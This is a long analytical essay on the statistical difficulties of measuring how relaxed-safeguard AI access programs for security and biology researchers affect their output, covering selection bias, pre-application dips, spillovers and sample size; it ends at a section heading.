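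*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined whether these laws affected research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. It counted papers, the researchers who wrote them, and the number of new authors each year. According to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, the study used *Klebsiella*, another group of bacteria, for comparison. Anything that affected microbiology as a whole, such as a general rise in publishing, should show up in *Klebsiella* research too.

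On these counts, research on the restricted pathogens grew. The number of papers and researchers rose after 2002, new authors kept entering the field, and more organizations worked together. The totals give little support to the expectation that the laws would drive people away.

The cost per paper, however, rose. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told The Scientist, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterward. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, a summary from a program linked to the researchers' university, describes a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. The anthrax figures alone imply a 5.7-fold increase, so the increase for Ebola was presumably much smaller. The summary also says the laws restricted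 international collaboration.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the laws, because the Bush administration raised funding for research on possible bioweapons at the same time. Suppose a government spends $2 million on anthrax research and gets 34 papers, then raises spending to $20 million and gets 60. Papers per million dollars fall from 17 to three, even though the field produces more papers. New rules could cause such a fall by requiring paperwork, background checks and secure storage. But so could a sudden rise in funding, if some of the money goes to weaker projects or to new laboratories that take years to produce results.

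A comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate the effect of the stricter rules from that of the extra money if *Klebsiella* got neither. A better comparison would be a pathogen that shared in the new funding but stayed off the select-agent list. Free AI credits create the same problem in access programs. The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of whether research achieved its purpose, since one paper on a vaccine that works is worth more to the public than ten on a vaccine that fails.

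Scientists disagreed about how much harm the rules did. The review *Pathogen Security* cites an argument by Casadevall and Relman that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. In the editorial *Bioterrorism*, published a decade after the anthrax letters, Imperiale and Casadevall (2011) cited the study by Dias and colleagues but still called the US system for overseeing life science research "functional and robust". They wrote that only ideas and money limited the pace of discovery. The editorial offers an opinion rather than a measurement and concerns oversight in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that vetting had made research several times less efficient.

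### What a study of defenders would need

These studies were possible because a government changed people's access on a known date, for reasons unrelated to how much they were producing. Members of an access program, by contrast, normally change their own access by applying. The researchers could also observe many people on both sides of the change. Hua estimates that reliably detecting a three-point change in the merge rate takes about 650 to 1,500 developers who switch models. Project Glasswing had only about 200 organizations in June 2026.

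Researchers also had existing records to use. GitHub stores the time of every public code change, and journals publish authors' names and institutions. Private security teams leave no such public records, but volunteers who repair open-source software often work in public. Claude Code can name a Mythos model in its credit line, just as it can Fable 5. A researcher could therefore follow some of the maintainers who have joined Anthropic's Defense Access tier since October 2026, although those maintainers would have chosen to apply.

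Even then, losing a tool suddenly is different from never having had it. A team that has built its routine around Mythos 5 may lose a week reorganizing when the model disappears, while a team that has always used Fable 5 already has other methods. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian beginners had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. A short suspension can also hide a loss, because people can postpone their hardest work. Anthropic told customers in June that it was trying to restore access as soon as possible, so a defender had good reason to leave a difficult exploit for later and work on something else.

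## How does self-selection distort the comparison?

People usually apply to join access programs, so part of the gap between members and ordinary users is probably selection bias. A short derivation separates this bias from the effect of relaxed access.

Let E stand for an average, with the group it covers after the vertical bar. Researchers observe members only with relaxed access and non-members only with standard access:

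observed gap = E[Y(1) | members] − E[Y(0) | non-members].

Nobody observes E[Y(0) | members], which is what members would have produced with standard access. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged, and regrouping the terms gives

observed gap = (E[Y(1) | members] − E[Y(0) | members]) + (E[Y(0) | members] − E[Y(0) | non-members]).

The observed gap equals the effect on members plus the selection bias. The effect on members is the average gain from relaxed access among the people admitted.

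Suppose we count the flaws that each of 1,000 security professionals finds and confirms in a month. Two hundred of them do attack-like work, such as penetration testing, which safeguards often block. The other 800 do work that safeguards rarely block. Only the first group joins the vetted access program.

| Findings per person per month | 200 who join | 800 who don't | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
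| With relaxed access | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.20 |
| With standard access | 6.0 | 3.9 | 4.32 |
| Gain from relaxed access | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.88 |

Members average 10 findings and non-members 3.9, a gap of 6.1. The effect of access on members is 4.0. The remaining 2.1 is selection bias, because even in the standard tier the 200 members would have found more flaws than non-members.

Different policy questions need different figures from this table. A developer deciding whether to close the program needs the 4.0, since the 200 members would make 800 fewer findings a month without it. A developer deciding whether to admit everyone else needs the 0.1, since that would add only 80 findings a month. The 0.88 is the average loss across the whole profession if there were no program, or 880 findings a month in total. The 6.1 is the wrong figure for all three questions. Multiplying it by 1,000 would put the total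 loss at 6,100 findings a month, about seven times too high.

Removing the selection bias still leaves 4.0 rather than 0.88. The textbook chapter Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* splits the gap into three parts to show why:

observed gap = average effect + selection bias + (share outside the program) × (effect on members − effect on non-members).

Here that is 0.88 + 2.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 6.1. The last term, 3.12, arises because the people who joined had the most to gain.

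Selection bias can also be negative. If safeguards hindered the 200 members so badly that they would make only 2 findings a month in the standard tier, the observed data would be the same, including the gap of 6.1, but the effect on members would be 8.0 and the bias −1.9. In a medical example from Causal Inference: The Mixtape, a doctor who knows which treatment is best for each patient gives five patients surgery and five chemotherapy. Surgery adds 4.4 years to the lives of those who get it, yet the surgery patients live 0.4 years less than the chemotherapy patients, because they would have done very badly on chemotherapy.

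### Who ends up in the relaxed tier

People who are rarely blocked have little reason to apply. Refusal messages often mention the program, too. In the forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user of OpenAI's coding tool quotes a block message saying that eligible researchers can apply for Trusted Access. So the people most likely to hear about a program are those whose work the safeguards have just interrupted. This makes the effect on members larger than the average effect. It could push the selection bias in either direction, because these people may be unusually productive at finding flaws, but the blocks also reduce what they achieve in the standard tier.

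Applicants then need evidence, preferably proof that Anthropic can check independently. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. If a study's outcome is the number of flaws found, a testing firm's credit for discovering a published vulnerability is an earlier measurement of the same outcome, so selecting on such evidence increases the selection bias. The filter also favors people who work in public, because a tester whose clients all insist on secrecy may be just as skilled but have less to show.

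The developer's choice of whom to admit mostly adds to the bias, since it favors credible and well-organized applicants. In biology, OpenAI asks for a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution and for authority to apply on the organization's behalf. A developer that also asks what applicants can't do with a lower tier, as Anthropic does for Specialized Access, favors those for whom access makes a large difference.

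Employers filter people again when they hand out seats. OpenAI says its life-science access form has organizations confirm that they give access only to people with "a defined, approved need". Anthropic advises companies to keep Specialized Access for the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks. A manager who follows this advice gives seats to the staff with the most to gain, so comparing them with their colleagues will overstate the benefit for staff in general. If she also favors her best testers, the comparison will overstate it further, because some of the difference will come from their skill.

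Finally, some people with a seat don't use it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which 17.5% of participants used AI for all four of their tasks and 20.7% for none, while the rest used it more often for the harder versions. Suppose that only 120 of the 200 members in the example use the relaxed tier, and the other 80 still make 6 findings a month. Members then average 8.4 findings, and the effect per member falls from 4.0 to 2.4, although those who use the tier still gain 4.0. The average across all members is more useful to a developer deciding how many seats to offer, and the gain among users is more useful to a tester deciding whether to turn the setting on.

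Counting only active users avoids this dilution but introduces another bias. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that people who work longer hours and are more motivated are more likely to adopt AI at work. Such people might have found more flaws in any tier. The opposite bias is also possible. In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), the 46 heaviest users among 109 survey respondents reported larger benefits, and one explanation the study considers is that they had performed worse than others before they had AI.

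Usage logs may not show how many people declined to use a tool. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines workplace use of ChatGPT, could compare active users by job title but had no data on how many employees held each job. It therefore could not calculate what share of each group had adopted the tool.

### Applying after a bad spell

People tend to apply when safeguards have just got in their way, so safeguards have often disrupted their work more than usual in the weeks before they join. The newsletter AppSec Santa describes such a case from May 2026. Claude Code refused to explain malware that searched victims' computers for AI coding assistants, and the refusal linked to Anthropic's program. The newsletter's author applied at noon, had approval by 3:27 p.m., and sent essentially the same question again, and Claude answered it.

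The before-and-after comparison is convincing here because only a few hours passed and the question barely changed. But that question is the one that led the author to apply. A record of the author's whole month would also include work that Claude had never refused, so the average gain would be smaller.

Monthly output is harder to interpret. Suppose one of the 200 testers usually makes 6 findings a month with standard access. In March a client wants exploits that the model refuses to write, and she makes only 3. She applies, gets relaxed access, and makes 10 in April, when she is back to her usual kind of work. Her output rose by 7, but it would have returned to 6 without the program, so relaxed access accounts for only 4 of the additional findings.

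Economists encountered this problem when evaluating job training in the United States, and named it Ashenfelter's dip. *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings to Estimate the Effect of Training* (Ashenfelter and Card, 1984) examines men who entered a federal program in 1976. Between 1970 and 1975, their inflation-adjusted earnings fell by $200, while those of similar workers rose by about $1,700. People often enter training after losing a job, and some would have found work again without it. *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 1995) cites later experiments in which applicants randomly excluded from training still saw their earnings rise sharply.

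Difference-in-differences doesn't remove the dip if the comparison group has none. If the non-members make 3.9 findings in both March and April, subtracting their change from the tester's leaves her apparent gain at 7. Using January as the "before" month would give the correct answer, 4. A researcher can therefore calculate the effect from several starting months and check whether the answers agree. In the job-training data, Ashenfelter and Card got estimates for men who finished the program in 1976 that ranged from a gain of $439 a year to a loss of $873, depending mainly on which year's earnings they assumed had led people to enroll.

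Using an earlier month as the baseline works only if the bad spell was temporary. If the tester had moved in March to a job that consists entirely of writing exploits, she would have stayed at 3 findings a month without relaxed access. If she makes 10 with it, relaxed access accounts for the full gain of 7. Bell and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training programs, where an analyst can't tell from past earnings how much of a fall is permanent. A security firm could at least check whether an applicant had changed roles or clients.

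Waiting for approval can deepen the dip in output before admission. An applicant for Red Team Access may wait more than two weeks, and if she expects to get in, she has good reason to save her blocked tasks until then. If she does, her output falls while she waits and jumps when she clears the backlog. She would otherwise have done some of that work earlier, so the first month after admission is a poor guide to later ones.

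### How the comparison group changes

Frustrated users can also leave the standard tier, which changes the comparison group. Suppose that of 100 penetration testers without relaxed access, half make 4 findings a month because they are frequently blocked and half make 8, for an average of 6. Members average 10, so the apparent effect of relaxed access is 4. If the first half switch to another company's model, the remaining testers average 8 and the apparent effect falls to 2, because the comparison no longer includes the people the safeguards hindered most. If the more productive half left instead, the apparent effect would rise to 6.

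The developer's own data could also exaggerate the loss of security work. A tester who switches to a rival's tool disappears from the developer's logs, but may go on finding flaws at nearly the same rate. To avoid counting her output as zero, researchers would have to follow everyone they first selected, whichever tool those people use later.

Non-members can also benefit from members' work. The notation above assumes that one person's access doesn't change another person's output, and Causal Inference: The Mixtape notes that the method needs modification when such spillovers occur. If members share their findings, the 800 non-members might each confirm 4.4 flaws a month instead of 3.9. The observed gap would shrink from 6.1 to 5.6, so the program would look less useful even though it was producing another 400 confirmed flaws a month. If the study instead counts newly discovered flaws, the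 program would look more useful than it is, because members' fixes leave fewer flaws for non-members to find.

Colleagues at one company work on the same software, which makes them useful to compare, but spillovers are a particular problem among them. Someone without relaxed access can pass a blocked task to a teammate who has it, and her record then looks much like a member's. Comparing whole teams would keep these exchanges within a group but leave far fewer units to compare.

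### Who is missing

The excluded users matter because some do the same work as members and may have the same requests blocked. In security, Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, so an estimate of the value of Red Team Access includes no data from independent penetration testers.

Biology programs leave out more people. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Organizations need an Enterprise or Business agreement to request GPT-Rosalind, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A separate academic plan accepts laboratories at universities in the United States. A small laboratory elsewhere whose members pay for their own accounts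 may have no way to get access.

Some of these people describe their situation in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account through which to apply. A doctoral student in the United States, whose department pays for their personal account, asks why individuals can't apply after an identity check. The researcher who started the thread worries that access will depend on belonging to selected institutions, which would hurt scientists in Brazil and other countries where resources are already unequal. These posts show that non-members include working scientists who wanted access, but people with complaints are more likely to post, so such threads can't show how common these problems are or how much work anyone lost.

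Excluded researchers may lose more to blocked requests than members would, because they have fewer colleagues and tools to help them. Or they may lose less, if a shortage of equipment limits their work more than blocked requests do. We can't tell which from the effect on members, because it contains no information about people outside the program.

### Evidence from other studies of AI use

Self-selection has distorted even randomized studies of AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran two experiments in which experienced open-source programmers listed the tasks they planned to do and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The second began in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported in February that its result was unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without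 AI.

The second experiment covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some programmers declined to take part and 30–50% said in a survey that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

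Self-selection can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose AI saves a programmer one hour on each of eight tasks and 18 hours on each of two others, an average of 4.4 hours per task. If she submits only the first eight tasks to the experiment, the measured average will be one hour.

METR's evidence for the direction of the bias comes partly from what programmers expected AI to do for them, which can be wrong. The study also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, so some people may have declined because of the money. Still, the refusals suggest that self-selection could distort research on access programs too. The keenest users stayed out of METR's study, which probably lowered its estimate, but they join access programs, which probably raises the estimate there. A defender who depends on relaxed access might also refuse to enter any study that could take it away.

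Collecting more data from the same self-selected users makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still describes only those users. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, examined studies that use chatbot conversations to estimate each occupation's exposure to AI. Computer and mathematical workers made up 3.4% of US employment but produced 52% of the conversations on Anthropic's enterprise service. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the conversations to match the workforce, the estimated link between exposure and employment shrank by 42% to 93%, depending on the company's data.

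Reweighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers can see. Suppose 20 of the 800 in the example joined along with the 200. Researchers could weight each kind of work by its share of the profession, and would get the correct average of 0.88 if the 20 gained the typical 0.1 each. But the 20 probably joined because safeguards hindered them more than their colleagues. If they gained 1.0 each, the reweighted average would be 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.6, nearly twice the true figure. Yin and Ogut likewise can't remove differences between workers in the same occupation.

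### Comparing people with themselves

Comparing each person with herself removes every difference between people that stays constant, such as skill or quality of education. In the example, comparing the 200 members' ordinary months with and without relaxed access would give 10 − 6 = 4.0, with no selection bias.

A Microsoft study shows how far this approach can go. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 of the company's software engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. They compared weeks in which the same engineer used the coding assistant Copilot a lot, a little or not at all. Their outcome was the number of completed pull requests, and their model was

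ln(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + a × coding time + b × browser time + Copilot use.

The "engineer" and "week" terms serve the same purpose as the developer and day terms in Hua's regression. The regression here also includes two measures of time because an engineer who works longer might both use Copilot more and finish more. The Copilot term for the heaviest-use weeks was 0.340, which corresponds to 40.5% more pull requests (e^0.340 − 1) than in weeks without Copilot. Light use was associated with 21% more and moderate use with 39% more.

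That result is causal only if, after these adjustments, nothing else raised both Copilot use and output in the same week. Heilman and colleagues can't test this directly, so they looked for evidence against it. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted her teammates' output, which makes a shared deadline an unlikely explanation. Using AI in programs such as Word and Excel didn't predict more pull requests either. The increase was largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files, which suggests that engineers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

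Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could still explain part of the increase. Their measure of use may also have inflated it, because they counted Copilot's suggestions as well as the engineers' prompts, and a coding assistant makes more suggestions when someone types more code. Of two engineers with the same 20 hours of coding time, one who is tracing a bug may see few suggestions and finish nothing, while one who is writing new code sees many and finishes several pull requests. The 40.5% could therefore be well above Copilot's real effect.

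Adjusting for time can also hide part of a benefit, because a comparison at equal hours leaves out the time saved when a tool lets someone finish the same work faster. For a penetration tester who spends two days rewording refused requests, saving those days might be most of the benefit of relaxed access.

### Can these methods repair access-program data?

Comparing members with their own earlier output would remove the 2.1 of selection bias in the example, but not the bias from a dip in output before they apply. Researchers could check for that dip by seeing whether output recovers during the wait for access. Anthropic says Mythos starts on partner cloud platforms about five business days after approval. If a new member's output is already rising during that wait, relaxed access can't be the cause of that rise. Five days is a short window, though, and people who are saving blocked tasks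 until they have access won't show a normal recovery.

A comparison like Microsoft's test on teammates would help detect causes other than looser safeguards. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused none of the requests to analyze logs, so looser safeguards should have little direct effect on log analysis. If members' exploit work rises by 60% after they join and their log analysis rises by 20%, credits or extra effort may explain some of both increases. Subtracting the second increase from the first would attribute 40 percentage points to looser safeguards, but that estimate could be too low, since members can spend the time they save on exploits reading logs.

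Another method, matching, pairs each member with a similar non-member. In the example, no non-members do attack-like work, because all 200 people who do it joined. A researcher would have to match penetration testers with people who rarely trigger a block, and no statistical adjustment can correct for that difference.

Suppose instead that 80 of the 200 stay out. Whether they are good matches for those who join depends on why they stayed out. If they lack only the right paperwork, they will make 6 findings a month, and matching gives the correct effect of 4.0. If they didn't apply because safeguards rarely block them, they might make 7.5, and the estimate falls to 2.5. If the developer rejected them for inexperience, they might make 4.5, and the estimate rises to 5.5. All 80 could have the same job title in each case, so matching on job title would not distinguish between the cases.

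Job training research gives some reason for optimism. In the 1980s, economists tried to reproduce the results of a randomized training experiment using comparison groups from national surveys, and as Bell and colleagues recount, few of their estimates came close. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, later found that changes in employment status, such as losing a job, predicted enrollment in training better than earnings did. When they matched people on their estimated probability of taking part, the selection bias fell considerably. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) sums up four decades of such work. Its answer to whether methods without randomization can match experiments is "sometimes they can".

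For access programs, the nearest equivalent to losing a job is probably a recent run of blocks. Researchers could match members with non-members who do similar work and met blocks equally often in the weeks before the members applied. Good candidates would be applicants whom a developer turned down or who never activated their access, similar to the comparison group Bell and colleagues proposed for training research. These applicants also wanted to join, so using them would account for some of the motivation that job titles miss. But Ashenfelter, who helped introduce difference-in-differences to training research, recalls in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor* (2014) concluding that only randomization offered a transparent and credible solution to the dip.

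Even a perfect match would recover only the 4.0, because there is no record of what non-members produce with relaxed access. Non-members who never meet a block and haven't changed what they ask would probably gain close to nothing from that access, so a researcher could fill in much of the average from block logs. But the logs can't be used to estimate the gain for a virologist without an institutional account, because they would show that safeguards blocked her requests but not what she would have done with the answers.

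## How much can small groups show?

Even if members and non-members differed only in their tier, their average output would differ by chance. Some people have a lucky month, and others happen to search code with few flaws left in it. In large groups this luck mostly averages out, but many access programs are small.

A study's power is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they care about. The smallest effect a study can detect while meeting both standards is called its minimum detectable effect. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research center known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, explains that a study may be unable to distinguish a smaller effect from zero.

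### What 40 people per group can show

For two groups of n people each, the rule in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* becomes

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(2/n).

SD is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person's output lies from the average. SD × √(2/n) is the typical chance error in the difference between the two groups. The 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 typical errors 5% of the time. For the measured difference to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 typical errors above it.

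With 40 people per group, the smallest detectable effect is 0.63 standard deviations (SD). According to the World Bank post, the SD is about equal to the mean for many outcomes that are always positive, such as wages. The number of flaws people find probably varies more relative to its mean, since some find dozens and others none. If the SD is 1.5 times the mean, the smallest detectable effect is about 94% of the mean, so members would have to find nearly twice as many flaws as non-members for the study to detect a difference. Halving the smallest detectable effect would take four times as many people.

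If the study found no difference, its 95% interval would still run from about −66% to +66%, so relaxed access might raise output by half without the study detecting it. J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* distinguishes "absence of evidence" from "evidence of absence", and this result would be only absence of evidence. With 56,000 people per group, the interval would extend less than 2% either way, and finding no difference would be good evidence that the safeguards reduce output little on average.

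Small studies can also overstate effects. If relaxed access really raises output by 20%, the study with 40 per group will detect the gain only about 9% of the time. When it does, the estimated gain will be at least 66%, because nothing smaller would be statistically significant. If researchers publish only significant results, the published estimates will be more than three times the true gain.

### Why colleagues count for less

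The rule assumes that each person's output is independent of everyone else's. Colleagues share code, managers and targets, so a company with old, neglected software may have 75 people who all find many flaws. Researchers measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, the share of all variation in output that comes from differences between organizations. They then divide the number of people by the design effect:

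design effect = 1 + (people per organization − 1) × correlation.

With 75 users per organization, the limit for Red Team Access, and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 74 × 0.2 = 15.8. A study of 3,000 users in 40 organizations therefore has about as much information as a study of 190 independent people. With an equally large comparison group, the smallest change it could detect is about 43%, compared with 11% for 3,000 independent people. Adding organizations would help much more than adding staff at the same 40, because those staff can never count as more than 200 independent people (40 / 0.2), however many take part.

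This penalty applies when everyone in an organization is in the same tier. If each organization has people in both tiers, shared code and managers affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out when the groups are compared, although colleagues can still pass blocked tasks to one another.

Benchmark trials can be clustered too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that the 50 trials in Anthropic's test of multistage attacks were ten challenges, each attempted five times. Without CVP access, safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. With Red Team Access, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 trials, which must have come from at least seven different challenges. If the tier made no difference, the chance that all seven would favor Red Team Access is 1 in 128. Ten challenges were enough to show a difference because the safeguards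 affected all of them. The four successes under Defense Access are much weaker evidence because they could all have come from a single challenge.

### When safeguards affect only a little of the work

In ordinary use, most sessions never trigger a safeguard. Suppose safeguards affect 5% of sessions, about the upper limit Anthropic reported for Fable 5 at launch, and halve the output of those sessions. The average loss is then 2.5%. If a researcher measures one session from each person, and the SD is still 1.5 times the mean, detecting that loss takes

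n = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.025)² ≈ 56,000 people per group.

J-PAL describes the same problem in programs with low take-up. If only half of the treated group takes part, the study needs four times as many people. If the effect occurs in only 5% of sessions, the study needs 400 times as many.

Measuring only the affected sessions makes the study far smaller, because the other sessions add only noise. The loss in the affected sessions is 50%, so about 140 of them per group would be enough, provided they vary as much as other sessions. The researcher would find that many among about 2,800 sessions.

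Companies that test changes to their websites often analyze only the sessions a change affects, which they call triggered analysis. Multiplying the average loss in those sessions by their share of all sessions gives the overall average loss. *Zero to Hero* (2021) shows that this is more precise than estimating the overall average directly from all sessions.

In access programs, affected sessions are hard to identify in the relaxed tier because the classifier doesn't block them there. A developer could run the standard classifier on members' requests without blocking any, and mark those it would have blocked. To find trained refusals, the developer would also have to send the requests to the standard model. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that finding every affected case takes a lot of resources. Checking a sample takes fewer resources but introduces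 a bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Another bias arises if the tier changes what people ask. Suppose half of all exploit tasks are easy and half are hard. Members attempt both, completing 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 70%. Ordinary users would complete 45% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, but they have learned not to attempt the hard ones. Comparing the sessions marked as affected therefore gives an estimated loss of 25 points (70 − 45). If ordinary users attempted the same mix of tasks as members, they would average 27.5%, and the loss would be 42.5 points.

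Blocks can also affect work on other days. A tester whose request fails on Monday may spend Tuesday writing the exploit by hand, and a study of blocked sessions would miss that extra time. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) reports that analysts more often select affected users than affected sessions. They then count everything those users do during the study period, including on days when nothing triggers. This would include the extra work on Tuesday but bring back some of the noise.

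### Rare, very large results

Counting flaws gives a minor bug the same weight as one that would let an intruder shut down a hospital. Weighting flaws by the harm they could do better reflects what defenders care about, but a few results can then dominate the average.

Suppose everyone produces 10 points of ordinary work a month and also has a 1% chance of finding a severe flaw worth 1,000 points. In a group of 40, there is a 33% chance that someone finds one. A single severe flaw raises the group's average from 10 to 35. With two identical groups, there is a 44% chance that only one finds any severe flaws, and that group will look at least three and a half times as productive as the other.

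Statisticians call such outcomes heavy-tailed. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. Individual sales commonly had an SD ten times the mean, and the median 95% interval for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an SD that large and 40 people per group, a study could reliably detect a difference only if members produced more than seven times as much as non-members. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) calculated that even a very large company's experiment on customer spending could detect only a rise of 7.5% or more, which was larger than most of the company's experiments would produce.

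One remedy is to cap extreme values or give them less weight. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (2021) argues for doing this aggressively, because it makes estimates much more stable, though somewhat biased. In an access program, the bias could be serious. If a severe flaw were worth 1,000 points and relaxed access doubled the chance of finding one from 1% to 2%, it would add 10 points per person. Capping each severe flaw at 50 points would reduce that gain to 0.5 points.

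Researchers can also estimate how many people benefit instead of the average benefit. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) gives an example with 120 participants in which 95% gain 2 and 5% lose 50, so the average effect is −0.6 even though nearly everyone gains. Access programs may have the opposite pattern, with most members gaining little and a few gaining a lot. Measuring the typical member's gain would then miss most of the program's value.

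Counting important results that happen often is more practical. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners and Anthropic found about 134,500 verified vulnerabilities, of which more than 33,000, or about a quarter, have been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic reported that most partners each found hundreds in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 400, about twice the average for the roughly 50 initial partners. Serious flaws were therefore common enough to count, although the few that could cause a disaster are too rare.

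### From members to other users

Even a precise estimate for a program's members may not apply to organizations outside it. For most Glasswing partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. Researchers could study ten times as many such companies and still learn little about a small-town water utility.

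The benefit may also depend on resources that only some users have. Gunter Ollmann, the chief technology officer of the security firm Cobalt, told SC Media that AI uncovers thousands of overlooked flaws when combined with deep access to source code and skilled people directing the search. A large software company has both, but a water utility that buys its software may have neither, although its aging systems may contain more flaws.

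Where the differences are known, researchers can again reweight the results. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example in which one group is half the size of another and triggers a feature 10% of the time rather than 50%. Suppose the smaller group is 100 log analysts, the larger is 200 penetration testers, and the feature is a safeguard that blocks their work. It would block 10 analysts and 100 testers. If each blocked analyst loses one finding a month and each blocked tester loses four, the total loss is 410 findings a month, or 1.37 per person. With the same rates and losses, a country with 200 analysts and 100 testers would lose only 0.73 per person. Researchers can't make this adjustment for a kind of work that no member does.

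Scaling up a result within one program requires a similar assumption. Partners found 129,000 of the vulnerabilities in the Glasswing total, a count that comes from 33 reports covering only some partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. If each report came from a different partner, scaling up to about 200 partners would multiply the partners' count by about six. This estimate would be right only if the partners who didn't report were finding flaws at about the same rate as those who did.

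### Which programs are large enough?

Daybreak is the largest program with a published size. In September, OpenAI reported that it included thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The table gives estimates of what Daybreak and three other programs could detect, assuming a correlation of 0.2, an SD of 1.5 times the mean and an equally large comparison group. The membership numbers are illustrative because neither company publishes exact figures.

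| Program | Assumed members | Count as | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak | 4,000 people in 2,000 organizations | 3,330 people | 10% |
| CVP, Specialized Access | 5,000 people in 200 organizations | 860 people | 20% |
| CVP, Red Team Access | 3,000 people in 40 organizations | 190 people | 43% |
| LSVP | 40 researchers in 10 laboratories | 25 people | 119% |

None of these programs could detect an average loss of 2.5%. But safeguards probably hinder penetration testers far more than that. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced nearly twice as many working exploits as Opus 5. If testers' output differed that much between tiers, Red Team Access's 40 organizations would be enough to show it.

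Glasswing could show even larger changes with a handful of partners. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast, and Palo Alto Networks' first regular patch release after it joined had five times as many patches as usual. But those gains came with a much stronger model, so they don't show that Glasswing is large enough to measure the effect of safeguards alone.

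Biology programs are in a worse position because they admit fewer people and their results take longer. A penetration tester may confirm ten flaws in a month, while a biologist may wait months for one experiment. Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales to health and life-science customers, says that research stalls between the experiment in the lab and the analysis on a computer (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). Faster answers from a model may therefore take a long time to affect a laboratory's results.

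The most valuable results in biology are also rarer. If a researcher has a 2% chance of finding a promising drug candidate in a year, the standard deviation is seven times the mean. With 40 researchers per group, relaxed access would have to raise that chance to roughly 11% for a study to detect the change. The true threshold is probably higher, because the rule is unreliable with so few successes.

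Pooling biology projects would increase the sample size but mix very different work. Anthropic says that projects under its rare disease research grants may be eligible for exemptions if they are likely to trigger its biology classifiers. One exempt project might design proteins while another looks for the cause of a genetic disorder, so a month's progress would be hard to compare between them.

Researchers could instead time computer tasks that give results within days, such as analyzing a dataset. But blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, which scored almost as well as Mythos 5.1 on most of Anthropic's biology tests. If the difference in people's work is equally small, a study of 40 researchers would almost certainly fail to detect it.

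## What do participants and developers keep to themselves?

Even a study with enough people needs records, and members and developers hold most of them. They have published a good deal about the flaws they found but far less about blocked requests, failed projects and time spent. Nobody appears to have compared members' results with those of similar people in the standard tier.

### What security teams have reported

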